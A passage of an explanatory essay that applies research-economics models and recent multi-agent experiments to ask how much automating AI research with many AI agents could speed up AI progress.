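1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, and 5 of those days go on steps that must be done in sequence. A hundred researchers can share the other 95 days of work and finish the project in 5.95 days, about 17 times as fast. A thousand researchers need 5.095 days, a speed-up of 19.6. No number of researchers can finish in less than 5 days, so the speed-up never exceeds 20. Think Insights' *Amdahl's Law* calls it a common mistake to expect nearly proportional gains from more people or machines without looking at the sequential part.

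As with the 200-step proof, only faster workers can shorten the sequential part. A thousand agents working at ten times human speed would finish this project in about half a day.

Amdahl's law also applies only to a single project of fixed size. A field can use extra researchers to start new projects, and then its progress depends on how much those projects add to the existing ones.

### The standard model of research

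Economists usually describe a whole field with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and *R* is the number of researchers. (The full equation also has a constant that sets the units.) The growth rate is a percentage, so if *A* measures the efficiency of AI software, a growth rate of 100% a year means that efficiency doubles in a year.

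The *duplication exponent*, λ (lambda), lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much extra researchers help. Doubling the growth rate takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and four times as many if it is 0.5. Trammell explains the difference by comparing research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its factories and staff can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

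The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time technology doubles, unless more researchers make up for it. For technology to grow at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β. The growth rate of technology is then λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for technology across the whole economy. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year since 1930, so the equation gives technological growth of 1.25% a year. In their scenario, AI research effort catches up with human effort and grows fivefold a year for the next decade. By the end of that decade, technology is about 50 times as productive as at the start, a gain that would take more than 300 years at 1.25% a year.

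That result applies an exponent from slow historical growth to a workforce that becomes about ten million times larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this difficulty and suggest that a fast-growing AI workforce might divide up the easiest work first. Each further task would then be harder to share out, so λ would fall as the workforce grew.

### Nine hundred times the labour

The gain from extra labour depends on λ and on whether the labour comes from more researchers or faster ones. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a laboratory replaces each of its researchers with 900 AI agents of equal ability and speed. Progress becomes 30 times as fast, because 30 is the square root of 900. If the laboratory instead replaces each researcher with 30 agents that think 30 times as fast, the total amount of thinking is the same, but progress becomes √30 × 30, or about 164, times as fast, because duplication reduces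 only the gain from numbers.

This calculation counts speed in full, so it overestimates progress if the agents have to wait for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025) allow for this delay in the same case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They set λ at 0.6 and assume that software progress depends half on thinking and half on computing power for experiments. The 30-fold increase in numbers then speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the 30-fold increase in speed by a factor of 5.5, or 15 together. After comparing this with surveys of AI researchers and other estimates, they settled on a median of 8 for the combined speed-up, with a range from 2 to 32.

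Davidson and Houlden also say they know of no good evidence about the value of the exponent λ. This is a serious gap, because with 900 times as many researchers, an exponent of 0.3 would give a speed-up of about 8, and an exponent of 0.75 would give 164. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up from a million times the research effort corresponds to an exponent of about 0.17 (a million to the power of one-sixth is ten). By this measure he was more cautious than Davidson and Houlden, though his figure also allows for the shortage of computing power.

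### Ideas get harder to find

The standard evidence that research gets harder comes from computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up this pace had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found a similar decline in output per researcher in other fields.

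A larger research workforce therefore speeds up progress only temporarily unless it keeps growing. Suppose the whole economy's research workforce suddenly became 900 times as large and then stopped growing. With a λ of 0.5, technology would at first improve 30 times as fast. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's β of 2.4, progress would slow to its old rate once technology had become about four times as productive. By then, the economy would still have made more than 110 years of ordinary progress in about 32 years.

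Genewein and colleagues reply to Bloom's finding by arguing that the number of artificial researchers can grow very quickly. A laboratory could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many for the same cost after about 15 months. The human workforce behind Moore's law took decades to grow that much. Genewein and colleagues conclude that rising difficulty may be only a minor obstacle, though they limit the argument to the thinking part of research.

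That limit affects the comparison with Bloom's figure because of how Bloom and colleagues measured researchers. The OECD explains that they divided total spending on research and development by the wages of scientists, so their "effective researchers" include money spent on equipment and materials. A company that makes 18 times as many copies of an AI chip designer does not also get 18 times as many laboratories and test machines. The reply is strongest in fields such as mathematics or software, where most of the cost is thinking or computing.

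### When progress feeds back into research

So far the number of researchers has been an outside input. If AI agents do all the research on AI software, better software lets the same chips run more agents, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, growth slows, even though the number of agents keeps rising.

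Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with agents that make progress by writing papers. One agent writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two agents. In one version, the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In the other version, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within 8 months, but Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress first. Research gets harder in both versions, but until those limits matter, progress speeds up unless the number of papers needed at least doubles each time.

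Equivalently, growth accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which Eth and Davidson call *r* or the *returns to software research*, is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort.

Moore's law, the usual example of research getting harder, easily passes this test. Over about 45 years, the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled about 22 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That gives returns of more than 5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for recent AI chips, though they warn that both may be too high because factories also improved through practice and larger scale. So output per researcher can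 fall steeply even in a field that meets the feedback condition. Chip research lacks a fast feedback loop mainly because factories have to turn its results into chips.

### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson started from an analysis by Epoch AI of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train such a program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. Dividing the growth rate of training efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gave returns of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

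Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because studies of efficiency miss some of the ways AI software improves. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a case where a laboratory gets no new chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year.

Five months later, Davidson and Houlden published a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached the median by adjusting the image-recognition figure step by step.

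| Reason for the adjustment | Returns after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image-recognition programs | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger computers to find new methods for | 1.7 |
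| Returns would fall by 2030 as software got closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but most are rough judgements, and a few determine the result. For example, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

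The feedback is weak even at their median estimate. With returns of 1.2 and their other central values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed-up comes from the sudden arrival of the automated workforce. They assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress, so an eightfold jump in the pace of software progress, sustained for a year, would by itself produce four years of overall progress. They put the probability that automation would fit at least three years of progress into one year without any new chips at about 60%, and the probability of at least ten years at about 20%. The three-year forecast would still hold if returns were slightly below 1, because progress would then slow down only gradually.

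A newer estimate is even closer to the dividing line. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) measured how quickly models become cheaper to train and to run. The cost of running them matters more for the number of agents. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year and research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Among the estimates Tadepalli collected for comparison, the central figure for language models is higher, at 1.89.

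Tadepalli also objects to the way the standard model adds researchers together. If *R* is just a total, some number of first-year computer-science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the total with a range of tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do. Growth then accelerates only if AI improves fast enough in two ways, by becoming more efficient at the tasks it can do and by taking over more of the remaining ones. In simulations that varied the inputs within the published evidence, both happened fast enough in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out computing power for experiments.

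METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, came to a similar view of the evidence after two of its researchers worked on the question with seven other economists. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How long growth could accelerate

Growth is called *hyperbolic* when the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, such growth reaches infinity on a definite date, which is where the idea of a technological singularity comes from. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, say that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They add that growth in finite systems usually slows long before that date and follows an S-shaped curve.

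The assumption is strong because the equation requires returns to stay above 1 through every later doubling, and the easiest discoveries come first. Davidson and Houlden accept this. In their model, returns fall steadily to zero at a ceiling, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first software that can automate AI research. They call this ceiling a massive uncertainty. If returns started at 1.2, they would drop below 1 once software was a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

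*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a limit missing from the equation. Each turn of the loop takes time, because developers have to build and train a new system before it can contribute. Acceleration would probably end once they could no longer shorten this cycle.

Two replies make Thorstad's doubt less damaging to the scenario. *Rebooting the singularity*, a response to critics of the singularity hypothesis, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and presents the weak version as much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. The forecast of three years of progress in one year also requires only a burst of growth, not a singularity.

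The other reply is that software research might not have to sustain the loop alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. This wider feedback makes the condition easier to meet, but the loop then includes slower parts of the economy, and the result still depends on growth continuing to accelerate.

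### How many researchers a field can use

In July 2026, Trammell published an objection that applies to all the models above. They allow for diminishing returns, but imply that a field can progress arbitrarily fast if it has enough researchers. He thinks this is wrong because a field can use only a finite number of researchers at any moment.

His example is a team trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

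Trammell calls such tools and methods *parallelization technology*. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them all at once. Researchers have usually been scarcer, so historical data contain little evidence about how a shortage of the technology would limit progress. Automation could make the technology the scarcer of the two within a few years.

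What happens next depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard conclusions hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technological frontier, growth accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

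In a simplified version of the argument, AI agents outnumber the researchers a field can use, and the usable number rises in proportion to *A*^*q*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*q*λ − β), so growth accelerates only if *q* is greater than 1/*r*. At Davidson and Houlden's median *r* of 1.2, the usable number has to rise by more than about 0.83 doublings for every doubling of software. If *r* were 3, it would only have to rise by more than a third of a doubling. The closer *r* is to 1, the less room a field has for delay in learning to use more agents.

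Trammell doesn't claim that the limit rules out an intelligence explosion or would necessarily delay one. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in the number a field can use, because copies are easier to coordinate. The limit might then be too high for a laboratory with a few hundred thousand agents to reach. His model also limits only the benefit of adding researchers, so more intelligent agents could still speed up research. But he considers the limit important and barely studied, and without an estimate of it, returns above 1 don't establish that growth would accelerate.

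He proposes an experiment to measure it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Each group would have the same amount of time, to separate the effect of duplication from the rising difficulty of a long project. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size can grow.

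NanoGPT already has a human baseline, because people compete to train it as fast as possible. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. However, NanoGPT is a favourable case for large groups, since anyone can check an idea by running the program and timing it. Even if thousands of agents could work usefully on NanoGPT, far fewer might be useful in a field where good ideas take years to recognise.

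## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Researchers have run smaller versions of the experiment Trammell proposes. The results range from large gains to heavy losses, even among studies published within a year of each other.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a type of task and a way of organising the work. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

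- Independent: members work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised: one agent assigns the work, checks it and combines the results.
- Decentralised: members debate as equals.
- Hybrid: a central agent directs the work, but members can also talk to each other.

Every system had the same tools, instructions and total budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so each member of a team could reason for much less time than an agent working alone. The budget seems to have limited reasoning tokens but not all other tokens. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

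The table gives the change in success rate for the best and worst kind of team, relative to one agent.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
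| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. In a centralised team, one agent read the news about a merger, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the central agent put their findings together. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting agent was necessary, and messages between the agents used up the budget.

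Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues concluded that teams tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is little left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. The 2026 journal version of their paper is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The results in the table fit this rule only loosely. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on office work, even though a single agent was already well above the threshold, and centralised teams lost 19.2% on command-line work, even though a single agent was well below it. The effect in their equation was also no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

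Kim and colleagues used records of the agents' work to estimate *error amplification*, a measure of how much extra work arises when coordination fails. It was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, in which one agent checks the others' work. This doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, which is only 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Checking evidently helps, but by much less than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 suggests.

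Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict success rates from the model, the task and the way the team worked. It explained about 37% of the variation in configurations kept out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of teamwork added almost nothing. The full equation was better at ranking, and picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the held-out cases, compared with 20% for guessing. It is a reasonable guide to whether a team suits a familiar kind of task, but not to how well the team will do.

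### A hundred agents, arranged three ways

A company with spare chips can give each additional agent a full budget rather than split one agent's budget, but it must then decide how to arrange the agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Their 12 tasks included writing fast programs for graphics chips, filling gaps in a formal proof and tracing groundwater pollution to its source. Each agent had its own workspace and 12 hours to work, or six on a task about attacking a web browser. A program scored the solutions.

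The simplest arrangement is *best-of-N sampling*, in which N agents work separately and only the highest-scoring result counts. Adding agents can never make that result worse, but the gains soon shrink. On every task, 50 lone agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. In the other arrangements, agents worked in teams with no manager or assigned roles, and members posted notes on a shared forum. A team's score was that of its best solution.

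The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On average, the best team scored 27% higher. The largest gain was on the formal proof, where the best team closed 54.8% of the gaps and the best lone agent closed 19.0%. The best lone agent scored higher on a chip-programming task where almost every attempt failed and, by a very small margin, on a machine-learning task.

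Wang and colleagues could afford to test a single team of 100 on only four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two of the tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 lone agents. This result is less certain than the comparison with lone agents, because they ran the team of 100 only once or twice per task. The forum may also have hurt its performance. Members of small teams could see a list of every post, but members of the largest teams saw only the newest 100 titles and the posts they had not yet read. On one task, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score.

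### Why many small teams won

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the best of several attempts. It assumes that the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates how many standard deviations above the mean the best of N attempts will lie.

The best of N attempts should be close to the level that only one attempt in N exceeds. Let that level be *u* standard deviations above the mean. Far above the mean, the chance of an attempt exceeding this level shrinks roughly as e^(−*u*²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives *u*²/2 = ln N, so *u* = √(2 ln N).

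If B agents work in teams of *k*, there are B/*k* teams, and each team counts as one attempt. The expected best score is therefore about

μ + σ × √(2 ln(B/*k*))

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation for a team of size *k*. Lone agents (*k* = 1) make the most attempts, but each has a low mean. A single team of everyone (*k* = B) makes one attempt, and since ln 1 is 0, its expected score is just its mean. Small teams have a higher mean than lone agents and still make several attempts.

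In one task, agents wrote a program to sort the points of a network into categories. A lone agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten scored 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. For 100 agents the formula gives:

- 100 lone agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × √(2 ln 100) = 52.1 + 11.8 × 3.03 = 87.9
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × √(2 ln 10) = 79.0 + 8.5 × 2.15 = 97.2

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. The formula gives results that are too high because the square root is accurate only for very large numbers of attempts. The exact values are 2.51 standard deviations for the best of 100 attempts and 1.54 for the best of ten, which give predicted scores of 81.7 and 92.1.

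These values also show how much better a team has to be to make up for fewer attempts. If the scores of lone agents and teams have the same standard deviation, the best of ten teams of ten should outscore the best of 100 lone agents when a team's mean score is more than 0.97 standard deviations (2.51 − 1.54) above a lone agent's. In this task, it was 2.3 above. The required lead shrinks as the number of agents grows, falling to 0.73 with 1,000 agents.

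The model correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. Its predictions were poor where scores were far from a bell curve, for example where many attempts failed outright. The measured scores are also uncertain, because each task had only ten or eleven runs of a team of ten.

Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and found that it benefited less from working in teams. Teams did better on three tasks, though on one of them by only 2% at 100 agents, and tied with lone agents on three others. Lone agents did slightly better on the formal proof, and they led on the browser task until both arrangements reached the maximum. This agrees with the tendency Kim and colleagues found, because a team can add little to an agent that already does a task well.

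### What sharing adds and what it costs

A team of ten agents uses as many agent-hours as ten agents working alone, so comparing the two isolates the value of sharing. The average team beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 of Wang's 12 tasks. On the network task, the average team scored 79.0 and the best lone agent scored 69.1. Team members labeled their reports of what they had tried with tags such as WIN and FAIL, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads a good idea quickly, but Wang and colleagues think it also makes a large team settle on one approach too early.

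Sharing results also helped agents doing research on AI models. In one test, *AutoScientists* (2026) had six agents improve the training of a small language model without seeing each other's work. They reduced its error in predicting text from 0.998 to 0.9833, while the full system, whose agents shared their results, reached 0.9777. The isolated agents found different improvements but could not combine them. They also ran fewer experiments (50, compared with 71 for the full system), which may account for some of the gap.

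Agents sometimes don't share their work until they have a reason to. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked on further training for a language model. For almost 16 hours they read each other's files but wrote each other no notes and used none of each other's models. The operator then told them that only the team's result would count, and they began to share without further prompting. From hour 21, every new best model combined the work of several agents. An automatic test scored every model, so the agents could tell which results were worth building on.

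Sharing information also doesn't stop agents from duplicating work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines two agents that shared a log and notes while improving a program. One added a feature that raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. The other had read the log before that result appeared, did not check it again, and built the same feature. Both noticed the overlap and wrote down the same next step. Within 13 minutes they had duplicated that step too, although one had claimed it in the notes. The exponent λ is meant to capture this kind of repeated work.

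A manager can prevent some duplication but may also slow everyone down. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned all the work, teams did worse than lone agents on all three reported tasks. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from each other only through it. In Kim's study, however, central direction gave the best results on financial analysis, where the parts of the work were clear from the start.

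Communication takes up a larger share of the work as a team grows. In Kim's data, the number of turns the agents took rose roughly with the 1.7th power of the team's size, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. The pattern comes from very small teams, but if it held for a million agents, each would need about 60,000 turns on a task that one agent finished in seven. A group that large would have to limit which agents communicate with each other.

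Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, measured the cost of teams with much newer models, the three sizes of GPT-5.6. In each of 200 tasks, the agents had to write a program that behaved the same way as a finished one, which they could run but not read. A lead agent could hand work to others, and chose to use four or five on average. Teams of the largest model did better than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. They also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, partly because in some versions the lead did nothing while the others worked. Letting the agents message each other as they worked did not improve the results.

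### Is there a best size for a group?

Several studies report that groups do best at some modest size, but the sizes mean different things. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions in turn. Larger models often did best with about four copies, while small models only got worse with more copies. All the models dated from 2024, and the samples were tiny. In algebra, for example, one model's accuracy fell from 72.5% with four copies to 64.7% with eight, a difference of four answers out of 51.

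Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested groups of up to 32 agents on building web applications. They found an optimum near eight, the size at which each agent used the fewest tokens. Groups of eight did not necessarily do the best or fastest work, and total token use kept rising with group size. The agents ran on an older model, an early version of Kimi K2.

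Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied the formula for correlated judges to groups of up to 30 agents. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of a model that debated gave answers barely more varied than a single copy's, because they already agreed almost completely before the debate. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies that only rechecked their own answers gave answers as varied as those of about six independent copies. When they read each other's answers, this number fell to 1.8. Wrong answers also add to variety, so less variety doesn't necessarily mean less accuracy, and debate corrected more answers than it spoiled. Mixing different models was the only change that raised the limit on variety. Most of the models tested were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

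The best group size also depends on what the extra agents do. Samway and colleagues put a large model in charge of 2 to 16 copies of a much cheaper one. When the copies investigated the original program and made plans, results kept improving as the group grew: 2 copies did 3.2% better than a single agent, and 16 did 7.1% better. When the copies wrote or tested code, results stopped improving beyond 4 copies. Each extra investigator could discover something new about the program, but extra programmers only split the same work into smaller pieces for the large model to combine. These results come from one run at each size.

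With 100 agents, Wang found that teams of ten did best on three tasks and teams of 50 on the fourth. With fewer agents, teams of two to six did best on some tasks. Where the best team size changed with the budget, it increased as the budget grew. So none of these studies supports a fixed limit of four, eight or ten agents for every group.

### Thinking longer or thinking in parallel

Extra computing power can also let one agent think for longer. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared this with parallel attempts on 456 difficult programming-contest problems, using a model with 36 billion parameters. In the sequential version, the model wrote a solution, then looked for mistakes and revised it for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 separate solutions and chose the one it rated highest.

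With 160,000 tokens per problem, the sequential version solved about 49% of problems and the parallel version about 45%. Sequential work uses tokens more efficiently because each revision can correct a mistake the model has just found. Parallel attempts take less time because they all run at once.

Revision stopped helping at about 55% of problems solved and 500,000 tokens. Sixteen parallel attempts with up to 16 rounds each raised the figure to 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens, about 15 times as many. Wang and colleagues saw a similar limit in longer sessions. Lone agents on the network task averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. So parallel agents are most useful after a single agent has stopped making progress, or when the result is urgent.

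Choosing among the attempts is also difficult. In one of Zhang's tests, the model wrote eight solutions per problem. At least one was correct for 54% of the problems, but the model, using its own checks, picked a correct one for only 48%.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Computing power as the group grows | What settles the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Fixed total, shared out | The team's own debate, checking or summary |
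| Wang and colleagues | Grows with the group | An automatic scorer |
| Samway and colleagues | Grows with the group | The lead agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grows with the number of attempts | The model's own checks |
| Li and colleagues | Grows faster than the group | One agent's summary of the discussion |

Differences in computing budget explain part of the disagreement. If a team has to share one agent's budget, each new member leaves less for the others, so performance almost inevitably peaks at some small team size. If every agent brings its own budget, a larger group has room to waste some of the total. A laboratory with hundreds of thousands of agents resembles the second case, so Wang's results are more relevant to it than Kim's. Kim's results are more relevant to a laboratory that is short of chips and has to choose between running more agents and letting each one think longer.

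A scorer can reverse the effect of the same arrangement. In Kim's web-research tasks, agents that worked separately did 35% worse than one agent, because nobody compared their answers before joining them together. In Wang's tasks, agents also worked separately, but a program picked the best result, so an additional agent could do no harm. (Automatic scorers can be wrong, which a later section discusses.)

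The structure of the task matters even with a large budget. Financial research and the investigation of an unknown program both consist of many small questions that agents can investigate at the same time. The steps in the Minecraft tasks must almost all be done in order, so by Amdahl's law a team can speed them up only slightly.

### From a hundred agents to a million

The results support the premise that a group can achieve much more than one member, provided that the work can be divided or a scorer can pick out the best attempt. On the formal proof, an average lone agent closed 3.5% of the gaps, the best of 100 lone agents closed 19.0%, and the best of ten teams closed 54.8%. Using more agents could also make up for a weaker model. For the price of five agents running a large version of GPT-5.6, Wang and colleagues could run eight teams of Qwen, which closed 52.0% of the gaps against 47.9%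 for the GPT-5.6 agents. But teams matched or beat the larger model for the same price on only half of the eight tasks they compared.

A million agents working on one problem would probably do little better than a hundred. One of Wang's tasks was to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and teams of ten agents wrote programs that averaged 13.1 runs per millisecond, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The formula, with exact values, predicts a best result of 15.6 from ten teams and about 20 from 100,000 teams. Ten thousand times as many agents would therefore make the program only about 30% faster. This prediction assumes that the bell curve holds for extremely rare results, and ten runs are too few to test that. Performance also levelled off in tests of MacNet, a fixed network that has grown past a thousand agents.

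A laboratory would have little reason to use its agents that way, since it could put 100,000 teams on 100,000 different problems. No experiment of this kind measures how much that would speed up a field. The studies also give no value for λ, because they mostly record a score after a fixed time or budget, while λ concerns the pace of progress. Estimating λ would require measuring how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result, on problems long enough for early discoveries to matter later.

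It is also unclear how the results would change with human-level agents. Better agents might divide work more sensibly and notice duplication sooner, and Li's larger models sometimes gained from working in groups while the small ones did not. But better agents also need less help on any particular task. For tasks that agents can already do, these two effects work against each other. Unsolved research problems are different, because even a human-level agent would usually fail at them alone. Kim's 45% threshold is based on how hard a task is for the agents doing it, so these problems would be in the range where teams could help.

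## What more agents cannot speed up

In March 2024, five current and former researchers at leading AI companies considered what would happen if 30 AI copies replaced each of their colleagues. Each copy would have that colleague's skills and think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the researchers' answers, which are a useful first test of the premise that only a shortage of labour holds research back.

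Most of them thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Another pointed out that robotics needs data from the physical world, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the copies' thinking.

They still expected research to speed up, because the copies would make fewer mistakes, such as wasting an experiment on the wrong question. The copies could also read the whole research literature, watch every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early. Some useful work, such as adapting a finished model to a particular job, also needs few chips.

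The researchers disagreed widely about the size of these gains. For example, their estimates of how much a company would speed up by running experiments at a smaller scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments need little compute, and the time people take to write the code is their main limit. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher doubted that training on people's ratings of answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, would have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

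| Researcher | Shorter period | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 (1.5 times as fast) | 30 years in 10 (3 times) |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 (3.3 times) | No estimate |
| 3 | No estimate | 60 years in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 (10 times) | 10 years in 3 or 4 (about 3 times) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 (3 times) | 10 years in 1 or 2 (5 to 10 times) |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times the present pace. The researchers disagreed on whether the speed-up would grow or fade. One expected the readily available improvements to run out unless computing power also grew. Another expected a new kind of algorithm within 3 to 10 years, which would give the copies a lot of exploratory work.

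These are informed guesses by five people from the interviewers' own networks, made before today's coding agents existed. But none of the five thought 900 times the labour would produce anything like 900 times the progress.

### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists use a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function to describe how far one input can replace another. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), applies it to AI research. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula is

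*Y* = (0.5 × *K*^ρ + 0.5 × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour. All three equal 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is below 0, the scarcer input limits how high *Y* can go, however much the other grows.

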